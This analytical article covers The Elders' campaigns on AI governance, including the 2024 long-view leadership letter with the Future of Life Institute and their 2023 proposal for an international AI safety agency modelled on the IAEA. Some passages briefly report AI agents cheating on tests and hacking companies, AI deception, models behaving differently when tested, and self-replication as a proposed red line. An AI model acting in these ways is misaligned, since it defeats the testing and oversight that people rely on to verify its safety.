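# The Elders on Artificial Intelligence: The 2024 Open Letter and the Group's Calls for AI Governance

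## Who The Elders are and who has led them

The Elders are an independent group of former heads of state, UN officials and human rights advocates who try to influence governments on peace, human rights and global risks. Nelson Mandela, the former president of South Africa, founded the group in 2007. The group took up artificial intelligence much later. In 2023 it proposed an international agency for AI safety, and in February 2024 it published an open letter that listed AI with climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons as a danger that governments were failing to manage.

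### Founding and membership

*Who we are*, a short history on The Elders' website, credits the idea for the group to the entrepreneur Richard Branson and the musician Peter Gabriel, who noticed that many communities look to their elders for guidance and wanted something similar for the world. Virgin Unite, the charitable foundation of Branson's Virgin Group, says in *The Elders* that the two men took the proposal to Mandela and that the foundation incubated the project with several partners. Mandela announced the group on 18 July 2007, his 89th birthday.

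The Elders list their membership criteria in their press profile. Members must no longer hold public office and must be independent of any government or other vested interest. They should also have earned international trust, shown integrity and built a reputation for "inclusive, progressive leadership". The sitting members judge whether a candidate has earned that trust, because the board appoints its own new members.

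In early September 2026, The Elders listed eleven members on their home page. Seven have been heads of state or government: Gro Harlem Brundtland (Norway), Helen Clark (New Zealand), Elbegdorj Tsakhia (Mongolia), Ellen Johnson Sirleaf (Liberia), Mary Robinson (Ireland), Juan Manuel Santos (Colombia) and Ernesto Zedillo (Mexico). The others are Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein, a Jordanian diplomat and former UN human rights chief; Hina Jilani, a Pakistani human rights lawyer; Graça Machel, Mozambique's first education minister and a co-founder of the group; and Denis Mukwege, a Congolese gynaecologist and Nobel Peace laureate. None of the eleven made a career in computing. Members who step down from full-time duties but keep a tie to the group become Elders Emeritus.

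### Legal form, money and methods

The Elders are legally a British charity. The Elders Foundation is a company limited by guarantee, with no shareholders, and the Elders serve as its trustees and directors. The organisation is small given how prominent its members are. *Learning from History, Leading for the Future*, its annual review for 2025, reports an average of 21 employees, income of £3.6 million and spending of £3.7 million. The board meets twice a year, an executive committee of members oversees the work between meetings, and the chief executive, Alistair Fernie, runs the London secretariat. The trustees are unpaid, but the foundation spent about £620,000 on their travel in 2025, a sixth of its total spending. This is to be expected, since the organisation relies mainly on its members' access to decision-makers.

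About £500,000 of the 2025 income came from the Dutch Postcode Lottery. The lottery also has a seat on the foundation's Advisory Council, as do people from Virgin Unite, the Skoll Foundation and other philanthropies. In the review, the trustees discuss the risk that outsiders may not see The Elders as truly global and independent. They respond to this risk with an even-handed approach and a geographical spread of members and staff. They do not mention donors when discussing this risk, though a sceptic would probably ask about donors first.

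The Elders divide their work into private diplomacy, public advocacy and partnerships. In private diplomacy, members meet heads of government or negotiators, give advice drawn from their time in office and sometimes help to broker a deal. In 2025, they supported private retreats where senior negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty on preparing for future outbreaks, could build trust and look for common ground. Public advocacy includes statements, open letters, newspaper articles, interviews and video, aimed mainly at decision-makers. Partnerships with think tanks, academics and campaign groups inform the Elders' positions and extend their reach, while the partners benefit from the standing of members such as former presidents.

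The Elders cannot make or enforce rules. At a UN conference on Israel and Palestine in July 2025, Santos, Robinson and Zeid were the only speakers who did not represent a member or observer state. This access was unusual, but only governments could decide whether to recognise a Palestinian state.

The Elders' partner for the 2024 letter was the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US-based nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, above all AI. Its president is the physicist Max Tegmark. According to Look to the Stars' *Global leaders sign Elders open letter calling for bold action*, members of The Elders and FLI led the letter together, and more than 100 public figures signed it. FLI presumably contributed its knowledge of the subject, and The Elders their connections to the people the letter addressed.

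### What the group means by an existential threat

Both organisations talk about "existential threats". Researchers on extreme risk commonly use the term in a strict sense, for dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. A disaster that killed tens of millions of people would not count if civilisation recovered. The Elders also use the term more loosely, for global threats that need a collective response.

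The Elders' *Strategy 2023-2027* (2023), the five-year plan that the board approved in 2022, uses "existential threat" in the looser sense throughout. The Elders wrote that they have the most impact when their objectives are focused and several members work on the same issue. They chose programmes on climate, pandemics and nuclear weapons, and described all three dangers as existential threats "requiring a collective response". A fourth programme dealt with conflict, which they called a threat in itself and a risk factor for other threats.

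Nuclear weapons come closest to the strict definition of an existential threat. The Elders pointed to almost 13,000 warheads and a weakening taboo against using them. Their case on pandemics is more mixed, resting mostly on COVID-19, which killed millions without endangering the species, and on modelling in which the probability of a novel outbreak roughly triples over the next few decades. Engineered pathogens, which the strategy also covers, are a more plausible threat to everyone. On climate, The Elders cited the 1.5°C limit, irreversible damage and the burden on the poorest, which are strong reasons to act whether or not warming could end humanity. When The Elders launched the strategy, they wrote that "some of these threats" jeopardise human existence, but they did not specify which.

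The strategy also contains the sentence "We are approaching a precipice." A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Nelson Mandela's organization The Elders backing x risk*, raises the possibility that the word came from *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book on existential risk. That is possible, but it is only a guess, and politicians have long warned of precipices.

AI was not one of The Elders' programmes in 2023. It came up in the nuclear chapter, where they grouped it with hypersonic missiles and cyber capabilities as technologies that give leaders less time to decide in a crisis and so raise the risk of war by accident or miscalculation. They treated AI there as worsening the nuclear danger, not yet as a separate one. A later edition of The Elders' *Strategy 2023-2027* widened the climate programme to "climate and nature" and otherwise kept the same four programmes.

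The foundation's accounts show that in 2024 it spent £1.1 million on a one-year project on existential threats, more than it spent on any of its four programmes. Outside grants for the project covered about half the cost. In 2025 the foundation moved some of the project's work into its other programmes, and in October of that year the board decided to add an AI programme. By October 2026, The Elders listed AI with climate, pandemics and nuclear weapons as an existential threat in *We are recruiting*, an advertisement for a director of corporate services.

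### Chairs and deputy chairs

Desmond Tutu, the South African archbishop who had campaigned against apartheid, chaired the group from 2007 to 2013. Kofi Annan, a former UN Secretary-General, followed him and served until his death in 2018. Mary Robinson took over on 1 November 2018, according to the Mo Ibrahim Foundation's *Mary Robinson appointed Chair of The Elders* (2018). Ban Ki-moon and Graça Machel became joint deputy chairs under her. They succeeded Brundtland, who had been deputy chair since 2013, according to Look to the Stars' *Mary Robinson appointed new Chair of The Elders*. Robinson, Ban and Machel were leading the group when it published the 2024 letter.

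Robinson was Ireland's president from 1990 to 1997 and then UN High Commissioner for Human Rights for five years. Ban was South Korea's foreign minister and then, from 2007 to 2016, UN Secretary-General. Governments concluded the Paris Agreement on climate change while he held that post. An earlier post is more relevant to controlling dangerous technology. In 1999, according to his profile, The Elders' *Ban Ki-moon* (2018), he chaired the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which prepares the system for verifying a ban on nuclear tests. Both therefore know firsthand how governments negotiate common rules and how they avoid them. Neither is an authority on machine learning. Their authority in a debate on AI comes from having run international institutions, so they are likely to be more persuasive on how to build an agency than on what an AI system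 might do.

On 31 October 2024 The Elders (2024) announced that Santos would succeed Robinson, and he has chaired the group since November 2024. As President of Colombia from 2010 to 2018, he negotiated an end to a civil war that had lasted more than fifty years, for which he received the 2016 Nobel Peace Prize. He joined The Elders in January 2019. Robinson remains a member. In a statement published with the announcement, she promised to keep up an active role, "particularly on the existential threat posed by the climate and nature crisis", but did not mention AI.

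Santos began with both deputies in place, as the review for 2024 shows (The Elders' *Long-View Leadership for Long-Term Threats* (2024)). Ban, then 81, resigned as deputy chair and trustee on 16 June 2025 and became Elder Emeritus. The Elders' *Ban Ki-moon becomes Elder Emeritus* describes this as stepping down from full-time duties. Ban has remained active, and addressed the UN Security Council on leadership and UN reform in December 2025. The 2025 review, which Santos signed in April 2026, lists Machel as the only deputy chair.

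The leadership does not appear to have changed again in 2026. Santos still wrote as chair in *My message from South Africa*, a newsletter dated 11 November 2026. The home page omits Machel's title, but this is weak evidence that she has left the post because the page gives only one-line biographies.

### The objection about moral authority

The Elders cannot compel anyone, so they depend on being listened to. In the 2025 review, Fernie writes that people often told him that year that wisdom and moral authority, the group's means of influence, do not work on leaders who respect neither. He heard just as often in reply that the state of the world makes the Elders' moral voice more necessary than ever. Fernie finds truth in both views and concludes that the group must adapt.

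The reply does not really answer the objection, because the world may badly need a moral voice that nobody in power listens to. The audience figures in the review do not help much either. Seven million views for a series of videos on nuclear weapons, or 5,800 media mentions in a year, measure how many people heard the Elders, and leaders can ignore the group even when its audience is large.

A better defence would start from cases. The review describes several from 2025, though these are all the group's own accounts of its work. The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May, despite the US withdrawal from the World Health Organization. The Elders had argued for the agreement publicly and privately, and the WHO's director-general sent them a formal letter of thanks. Negotiators had still not finished the annex on sharing pathogen samples and the benefits from them. In June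 The Elders wrote an open letter about Palestine to the leaders of Britain, France and Canada, and at the July conference all three countries announced their intention to recognise a Palestinian state. The Elders say their letter contributed to the momentum. It may have, but those governments were under pressure from many sides, and we can't isolate the effect of one letter.

Other efforts went badly. The Elders pressed privately for a nuclear agreement between Iran and the United States, but in June the United States and Israel bombed Iran. Helen Clark warned against holding elections in Myanmar under the conditions at the time, but they began at the end of the year. The regional bloc ASEAN did not recognise them as legitimate.

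A handful of cases cannot settle the matter, but they suggest that the method works mainly with governments that are already partly willing to cooperate, and on projects that can go ahead without the unwilling ones. It has little to offer against a leader who has decided to use force. Santos comes close to conceding the premise of the objection in his November 2026 newsletter, where he writes that states openly disregard the principles of the UN Charter. In response, he asks other leaders to speak up.

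The group's recent work on the International Criminal Court follows the same logic. *Defend the International Criminal Court or give a green light*, The Elders' October 2026 statement on US sanctions against the court, makes little effort to persuade the US government. It appeals instead to the court's 125 member countries and asks for one specific measure, activating an EU law that would protect European firms and other non-US operators providing services to the court. This looks like the adaptation Fernie had in mind, and it is sensible because it accepts that the objection is correct about one government and concentrates on persuading the others.

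It is less clear how far that approach can carry over to AI. A pandemic treaty is still useful without the United States because the countries that join can share samples and vaccines. But an agreement on the most capable AI models would lose most of its value without the United States or China, where the leading developers are, and other governments could not make up for the absence of either.

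## The February 2024 letter and its idea of long-view leadership

The signatories addressed the open letter to "world leaders" in general and did not mention the United States, China or any other government. The Elders (2024) and FLI released it on 15 February, the eve of the Munich Security Conference, where ministers and heads of government meet every year to discuss defence and foreign policy. They published it in seven languages. The signatories pointed out that half the world's adults faced elections in 2024, so they appealed to candidates as well as incumbents.

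### The argument

The Future of Life Institute's *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership* opens with the words "Our world is in grave danger." The signatories meant a set of threats that they believed put all of humanity at risk. Some press reports wrongly applied the phrase to AI alone. AI first comes up in the third paragraph, in the letter's most cautious sentence.

As evidence of the danger, the signatories cite a changing climate, a pandemic that killed millions and cost trillions, and wars in which the use of nuclear weapons has been openly raised. They offer no comparable example for AI. The Elders' 2023 strategy described humanity as approaching a precipice, and in the letter they and their co-signatories wrote that we are at one. They also wrote that some of the threats jeopardise "the very existence of life on earth". That claim is too strong for most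 of the list, because a nuclear war or a pandemic might conceivably end humanity but would be very unlikely to end all life.

The signatories argue that the knowledge and resources to deal with these threats already exist, but that too many leaders lack the political will or the capability to use them and prefer short-term fixes. No country can tackle the biggest risks alone, but countries working together could address them all. The signatories therefore want leaders to change how they make decisions.

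This is fairly convincing for pandemics, because governments know how to watch for outbreaks and pay for vaccines but often fail to do it. It is much less convincing for AI. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, FLI's announcement of a later campaign, Hardin (2026) reports a warning from leading experts that we do not know how to control superintelligence, meaning AI that could outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. If they are right, part of the necessary knowledge is missing, and political will cannot replace it. The signatories may only have meant that governments know how to build institutions and write treaties. That claim is easier to defend, but it leaves out the problem of how to control superintelligence.

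Short-sightedness is also an incomplete explanation, because a president who thinks decades ahead may still decide to race for more powerful AI if slowing down alone would give the lead to a rival. The signatories' own point that no country can succeed alone implies this. Several governments would have to take the long view at the same time and trust each other to keep to it, and the letter offers little guidance on how to achieve that.

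### What the term means

The signatories define long-view leadership as the determination to resolve hard problems instead of just managing them, the wisdom to decide on the basis of evidence and reason, and the humility to listen to everyone affected. Long-view leaders also have the moral strength to deal with both present problems and distant dangers, "often at the expense of vested interests". The letter does not specify whose interests these are. Ban repeated the phrase a month later in *We need to see an urgent change of direction in global decision-making*, but wrote of leaders' "own vested interests", which makes the demand more personal and leaves out companies and lobbies.

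Five commitments follow from the definition. Leaders should have the courage to:

1. look beyond the political cycle and find solutions for present and future generations;
2. accept that lasting answers take compromise and collaboration;
3. show compassion for all people, through sustainable policies that respect equal dignity and rights;
4. uphold international law, and accept that durable agreements need transparency and accountability;
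5. offer a hopeful vision of a shared future instead of exploiting past divisions.

Only one of these is really about time. A government that planned fifty years ahead for its own advantage would take a long view in the ordinary sense, but it would fall short on compromise and probably on international law. The term therefore describes a political outlook, roughly the one The Elders have promoted since 2007, with foresight added.

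In The Elders' *What is long-view leadership and why are Elders calling for it?*, Robinson explains that the aim is to help people struggling now as well as future generations, and that decision-makers should not neglect today's challenges. The Elders used the phrase "long-view leadership" again in the title of their annual review for 2024.

### Four requests, one of them vague

The letter lists four tasks on which governments "can get to work now": agreeing how to finance a transition to clean energy, relaunching arms control talks to reduce the risk of nuclear war, concluding a fair treaty on pandemics, and beginning to set up global governance of AI so that AI becomes "a force for good, not a runaway risk".

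The request for a pandemic treaty is the easiest to check. Governments were already negotiating one, failed to conclude it at the World Health Assembly in 2024 and adopted it a year later. The request for talks on nuclear weapons is looser, because the signatories specify neither the parties nor the weapons, but readers can still check whether talks take place. On AI, the signatories don't specify an institution, a rule, a deadline or who has to act, so a government could host one conference and claim to have started.

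This vagueness looks deliberate. The Elders had proposed an international AI safety agency the year before, and FLI had asked for a pause in training the most powerful models, but neither idea is in the letter. In 2023 The Elders had also called the potential consequences of uncontrolled AI "so catastrophic" that the industry could not regulate itself. In the letter, the signatories write that we do not yet know how significant the emerging risks of AI will be. These statements are compatible, since an outcome can be catastrophic without anyone knowing how likely it is, but the tone changed considerably. The most likely reason is the breadth of the coalition, because people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree that somebody should govern it.

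The Elders soon returned to firmer language. *Long-view leadership*, their web page for films they released that September, lists "ungoverned AI" among the existential threats. In January 2025, Santos wrote in the review for 2024 that unregulated AI, like the other three threats, could cause "catastrophic, irreparable damage".

### Who signed

More than 150 public figures from nearly 60 countries signed the letter at launch. The Elders name 50 of them on their website. All eleven Elders active at the time signed, as did two Elders Emeritus. Denis Mukwege signed six weeks before he joined the group.

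Many of the other signatories had held high office, such as the former prime ministers Gordon Brown of Britain and Julia Gillard of Australia. Some had run international negotiations or institutions, including Christiana Figueres, who led the UN's climate work, and Mohamed ElBaradei, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Climate activists, Nobel Peace laureates and musicians also signed, as did business figures including Richard Branson and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Another signatory was Charles Oppenheimer, a grandson of the physicist who led the development of the atomic bomb.

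Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the only two of the 50 known mainly for AI research. Both have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Three others, including Max Tegmark, came from FLI. None of the 50 held a post at a leading AI developer.

The letter is also open to the public, and in 2026 FLI's page showed 2,672 signatures. The Elders reported nearly 4,000 in their review for 2024. The higher figure may include names they collected elsewhere, such as at a May 2024 event on climate and nature in Brazil, where The Elders and FLI gave the audience another chance to sign. In one passage of the review, The Elders describe all of these signatories as "global leaders, experts, and public figures", which is surely an exaggeration, since anyone can sign.

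The review lists coverage by *Le Monde*, the BBC World Service, Bloomberg TV and *El Mundo*, and in March 2024 Robinson and Tegmark made the case again in an article for *Le Monde*. But the Elders' media mentions rose by only 6% for the year, and they credit their work in Brazil for much of the growth there. Evidence that the letter changed any government's policy is harder to find.

### FLI's letters of 2023 and 2025

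FLI has published open letters on technology since 2015. Two of its other AI campaigns had far more signatures than its campaign with The Elders.

| Campaign | Request | Addressed to | Signatures on FLI's site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | AI labs | 31,810 |
| Long-view letter, February 2024 | Change how leaders make decisions, and start to build global governance of AI | World leaders and people seeking office | 2,672 |
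| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in | Nobody in particular | 134,015 |

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* has about fifty times as many signatures as the letter with The Elders, but the two campaigns had different aims. The statement is meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, according to the context printed with it, so every extra name helps. FLI also counted 5,000 signatures from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Elders needed signatories whom a foreign minister would recognise, and they had most of them on the first day.

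The Future of Life Institute's letters on nuclear weapons are a fairer comparison, because they also dealt with what governments should do. Its *Open Letters* page lists 998 signatures for a 2022 letter against nuclear escalation over Ukraine and 3,789 for a 2018 letter supporting a UN ban. By that standard, the long-view letter drew about as many signatures as one would expect.

The requests also became stronger over time. One signatory of the 2025 statement, writing in Asia Times, contrasted it with the temporary pause proposed in 2023 and described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who also signed, disagreed. Hardin quotes him as saying that it "is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Under either reading, nobody could build superintelligence until somebody showed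 that it was safe, so the disagreement matters less than it seems to.

Mary Robinson signed the 2025 statement. She is the only Elder among the prominent signatories listed in the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, and FLI's announcement identifies her as a former Irish president, not as a member of The Elders. She had already handed over the chair to Santos, so her signature did not commit the group. Branson, Hinton, Bengio and Yuval Noah Harari also signed both the statement and the 2024 letter. Robinson said the pursuit of superintelligence threatens "the very foundations of our common humanity", whereas the letter she had signed twenty months earlier treated the size of the risk as unknown.

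### Is the letter too broad, and too easy to agree with?

Climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI are different problems. Nearly everyone produces emissions, while nine states have nuclear weapons and a few companies build the most capable AI models. A government that wants to reduce one of these dangers gets little guidance from a letter about all four, and AI, as the newest, is likely to get the least attention. This seems to have happened in Munich. Ban writes that The Elders' delegation discussed peace, nuclear arms control and a pandemic agreement with ministers and officials, and that Ukraine and Gaza were the central priority. He does not mention AI.

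The Elders answer that the threats are connected. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Leadership on Existential Threats*, a summary of a grant to the group, describes them as "four interconnected existential threats". There are real links, such as AI that helps someone build a weapon, but linked problems can still need different solutions. A more persuasive reason to group the four is that they share a cause. Leaders gain little from preventing disasters that may come after they leave office, and each country would like the others to bear the burden. The letter is mostly about this failure of leadership, and the grouping is reasonable for that purpose.

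The grouping also lets people with experience of older threats contribute to the debate about a new one. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, for example, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) cite nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that governments have managed before. Üzümcü formerly ran the international body that polices the ban on chemical weapons. Such precedents support the view that AI can be governed, but they don't show which rules it needs.

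Another criticism is that nobody opposes the five principles, so leaders can agree to them without committing to anything. Arguably, though, the commitment to international law does have opponents, some of them in power, and shared principles give The Elders something to hold a leader to in a private meeting. They have promised to invoke long-view leadership in all their exchanges with heads of state and government. But this works only if it is clear what would violate the principle. It was clear enough for the pandemic treaty. The criticism is largely correct for AI, because a leader could sign every line of the letter and change nothing. The Elders published a policy paper on climate and nature in 2024 and one on pandemics in January 2025, but their review for 2024 mentions no such paper on AI.

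### The films and the New York event

In September 2024, shortly before the UN's Summit of the Future, The Elders and FLI released a series of short films on solutions to the four threats. Robinson and Zeid introduce the experts. Russell, who co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI, appears in the AI film with Kate Kallot, the founder of Amini, a company that uses AI to make up for Africa's shortage of environmental data.

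The Elders' *Long-View Leadership Digital Partner Pack* (2024), made for organisations promoting the films, summarises the AI film's messages. It says AI is developing so fast that policymakers may be unable to catch up, and that developers are on the way to systems that exceed human capabilities, with no guarantees about what internal goals these might have. It argues that legislators should therefore set red lines, such as a ban on AI systems replicating themselves or advising terrorists on building weapons, and make developers prove that their systems do not cross them. It adds that only a multilateral approach rooted in human rights can ensure that everyone benefits.

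The warnings about internal goals and the red lines presumably came from Russell, given his field. They are much more specific than anything about AI in the letter. The rule that developers bear the burden of proof is demanding, because testing a model without seeing dangerous behaviour does not prove that the model is incapable of it. Applied strictly, the rule could have kept powerful models off the market until researchers found better methods. It resembles the condition in the 2025 statement, though the film's red lines concern particular behaviours and the statement covers a whole class of systems.

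On 20 September 2024 The Elders held a public event in New York for about 200 guests, including diplomats, UN officials and philanthropists. Tegmark gave the keynote, mainly on nuclear weapons and AI, and one of the two panels was about governing AI. All the Elders signed an "Intergenerational Call to Action" they had written with a group of young experts. The Elders also commissioned a poll of 10,000 people in the United States, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia about existential threats.

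### Who paid for the campaign

The Elders' accounts list £554,000 in outside grants for the 2024 project on existential threats. The accounts do not break this total down by donor, but the donors have published their own figures.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was one of them, and lists a recommended grant of $294,160 to The Elders for the Long-View Leadership project. The Templeton World Charity Foundation awarded $258,871 for the year from March 2024, and the Packard Foundation gave $150,000 in 2023 for the campaign and a symposium. The three grants total about $703,000, or roughly £550,000 at 2024 exchange rates. This is so close to the total in the accounts that they probably make up nearly all of it. If so, FLI paid for about a fifth of the project's £1.1 million cost. The estimate is rough, because FLI published its entry only in February 2025 and the Templeton grant ran into that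 year.

FLI was both The Elders' partner and one of their main funders for this work, so a sceptic might suspect that it was paying for a more respectable platform. The letter contains neither the pause FLI wanted in 2023 nor the prohibition it wanted in 2025, which counts against the crudest version of this suspicion. FLI's money could still have affected which subjects the campaign covered, since AI was not one of The Elders' programmes at the time. But The Elders had already called for international control of AI in 2023, and Templeton, which does not campaign on AI, also funded a project that covered all four threats.

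## The proposal for an international AI safety agency

The Elders made their most specific request on AI nine months before the open letter. At the end of a board meeting in Seoul in May 2023, all eleven members called for a treaty to create an international AI safety agency. In *Reflections from the Elders' board meeting in Seoul*, Zedillo explains that uncontrolled AI had become more salient since their previous meeting in October 2022, as "an additional existential threat" beside the three in their new strategy. ChatGPT came out between the two meetings. The Elders also cited a warning that the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published on 30 May, in which industry leaders compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war, so their own statement must date from 30 or 31 May.

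### From the General Assembly to a treaty

The Elders proposed that a country or group of countries ask the UN General Assembly to have the International Law Commission draft a treaty establishing the agency. The Commission consists of 34 legal experts whom the Assembly elects to codify and develop international law. Its drafts are not binding, so governments would still have to negotiate, sign and ratify the treaty. The agency would open once enough of them had ratified it.

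This route is attractive because no state has a veto in the General Assembly, so a small country could start the process over the objections of the United States or China. Trinidad and Tobago did something similar in 1989, when it revived the idea of an international criminal court. But the route can be slow. The court took 13 years to create, and at the same pace an AI agency requested in 2023 would be created in 2036. The Commission finished a draft in 1994, governments adopted the court's statute in 1998, and the court was established in 2002 without the United States, China or Russia as members.

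The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which The Elders named as a model, was set up in less than four years. President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, a small group of governments drafted its statute without the International Law Commission, and it opened in 1957. The Elders wanted a government to act "as a matter of priority", so it is odd that they borrowed the IAEA's design but not the process that created it.

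No government is known to have made the request, and The Elders do not seem to have pressed hard for it. In his newsletter, Zedillo repeats the call for a "new global architecture" but does not mention the Commission or the treaty it was to draft. He promises the group will monitor developments and look for ways to respond through its existing programmes.

### The bargain behind the nuclear model

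The other model was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them in return for access to civil nuclear technology. The five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 may keep their arsenals but promise to negotiate disarmament. The IAEA checks that the states without weapons keep their promise. These states declare their nuclear material, and inspectors compare the records with what they find on site, using seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. If the two don't match, the agency's board can report the state to the UN Security Council.

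The Elders wanted the new system to respect international law and human rights treaties and to share AI's benefits with poorer countries. They wrote that no existing agency had the mandate and expertise for this. They were precise about how to create the agency but did not specify what its inspectors would inspect, whether it could stop a company from training a model, or what would happen to a state that broke the rules.

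In an interview during the Seoul visit, Robinson called the IAEA "kind of a good model" because countries gave something up and received civil energy in exchange (Kwon, 2023, *Robinson, Ban call for collective action towards AI regulation*). Similarly, she said, countries affected by AI but not responsible for it should get fairer digital access.

Under the NPT, countries that give up nuclear weapons get access to civilian nuclear technology in return. Under Robinson's version, most countries would receive benefits without conceding much, because they have no frontier AI to give up. The restraint would have to come from the United States and China, which already have the technology and would get little in return. Her version may well be fairer than the NPT, but it lacks the exchange that persuaded states to sign that treaty.

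### Robinson's call for binding rules in 2024

Robinson returned to the proposal in a 2024 statement of her own, which The Elders left undated. She wrote it between late May and mid-September, probably towards the end of that period. She calls the AI Seoul Summit "recent", and the UK government's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for advancing AI safety, innovation and inclusivity* (2024) is from 22 May. She also looks forward to recommendations "in the coming weeks" from the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, whose report was out by 20 September, the date of PBS's interview with the body's co-chair, *U.N. Report Warns AI May Increase Global Tech Inequality* (2024).

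Her main complaint was that private companies were making most decisions about AI without serious checks. She welcomed the cooperation between the United States and China in Seoul but pointed out that the commitments there were voluntary. She thought agreements between corporations and a small number of nations were not enough and that the world needed "binding, globally agreed regulations". On behalf of all the Elders, she reaffirmed the 2023 call, using the word "body" instead of "agency".

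She named the European Union's AI Act and a California bill, SB 1047, as encouraging developments. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols and to be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, within weeks, or at most a few months, of her statement. It might have been the most important binding AI rule in the country, because many of the leading American developers have their headquarters in California.

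The veto supports Robinson's view that governance can't depend on a few jurisdictions, but it also suggests that a global rule would be hard to get. California has since adopted a lighter law, and other states have followed. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lawmakers behind three state laws describe recent reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies as a warning shot.

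### Retreat or first step?

In September 2024, governments at the UN's Summit of the Future in New York adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. In it they supported an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. The Elders (2024) responded on 21 October with a statement that all twelve members signed. They urged governments to carry out the Compact, praised the proposals for the panel and the dialogue, and welcomed the advisory body's recommendation that the UN play a "connecting role" among the many existing efforts on AI.

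In the statement, the Elders did not propose an agency or a treaty, or cite nuclear governance as a model. They kept the phrase "existential threat" and asked for "meaningful and enforceable regulation", but did not say who would enforce it. They also applauded "sub-national" initiatives three weeks after the California veto, which they did not mention.

This was arguably a sensible first step. Governments are unlikely to give inspectors real powers before they agree on what the danger is, and a scientific panel could help them agree. The advisory body had left a stronger institution for later, in case the risks became more serious. The Elders may have decided to back what governments had just accepted and return to the agency when it had more support.

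The October text is better described as a retreat from the agency proposal, probably a tactical one, than as a step towards it. If The Elders wanted the panel to lead to an agency, they could have said so in one sentence but did not, even though Robinson had reaffirmed the proposal only months earlier.

The Elders later proposed a weaker version of the idea. On their current programme page, *Artificial Intelligence*, they ask governments to "work towards a global norm-setting body". Such a body writes standards, but the IAEA also sends inspectors to check whether states comply, and that power was the main reason to choose it as a model. In the last listed episode of *ProHuman*, The Elders' podcast with FLI and the magazine Foreign Policy, Robinson discusses why the world might need one or more new institutions for AI.

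### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Nuclear inspectors know what to look for, and roughly how much of it matters, because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are scarce and difficult to make. The chemical weapons inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), also had physical material to measure. Its head told Diplomat Magazine that by July 2023 states had destroyed all 72,000 tonnes of their declared chemical weapons under its verification. That total covers only declared weapons, and it is much easier to confirm that a known stockpile is gone than that no hidden one exists.

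A trained AI model is a set of files that someone can copy and hide on ordinary storage. The hardware used for training is easier to find, because a frontier model requires huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies make, in data centres that draw a great deal of power. An agency could count the chips and visit the largest data centres. It would then know who was able to train a powerful model, but it would still have to test the model to find out what it could do.

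Testing is the weaker part of the proposal. In Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, cites growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI and says science cannot currently guarantee that more capable systems will not cause catastrophic harm. A model may behave differently because it is being tested, so a passed test is less conclusive than an inspector's finding that a store holds the right amount of plutonium.

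AI could make verification harder or easier, even in an older field like chemical weapons control. In an overview of findings on AI, the OPCW (2026) warns that automated and AI-enabled laboratories "may alter traditional indicators", but it also sees ways to use AI to improve verification.

People probably overrate the difference in ownership between early nuclear programmes, which governments ran, and frontier AI, which private companies build. Treaties bind states, but a state can pass a law requiring its companies to admit inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention already works this way, and the OPCW routinely inspects commercial chemical plants. AI companies would object that inspectors might leak trade secrets. Chemical firms had the same fear, so the treaty includes rules on confidentiality.

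The speed of AI development is a more serious problem. The amount of plutonium in a bomb has not changed enough since 1970 to make the NPT obsolete, but technical limits for AI written into a treaty in 2023 would have described systems that are now far behind the leading ones. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, the astrophysicist Daniel Holz said in July 2026 that AI is "developing faster than humans can comprehend". A treaty could partly address this by setting the agency's powers and letting the agency revise the limits, but it could do little about the years that would pass before the agency opened.

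The proposed agency would depend on the consent of the leading states. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of the NPT together because each wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons and neither had to give up its own. An effective AI agency would restrict the leading states themselves. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that at the General Assembly in September 2026, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

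### What defenders of the comparison reply

In their TIME article of 17 September 2026, Robinson and Üzümcü cite nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as precedents. Üzümcü led the OPCW from 2010 to 2018, and his experience there is arguably more relevant to AI than the IAEA's. The chemical weapons treaty applies the same ban to every member, and under it the United States and Russia destroyed the world's two largest declared stockpiles. Powerful states have therefore agreed to restrict themselves and let inspectors check that they complied. This was easier because their armed forces had little use left for chemical weapons, whereas governments expect great military and economic benefits from AI.

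The Elders' other precedent, infectious disease, supports a less powerful agency than the one they proposed in 2023. The World Health Organization collects evidence, issues warnings and helps countries prepare, but it cannot send inspectors into a country that refuses them. A similar body for AI would still be useful.

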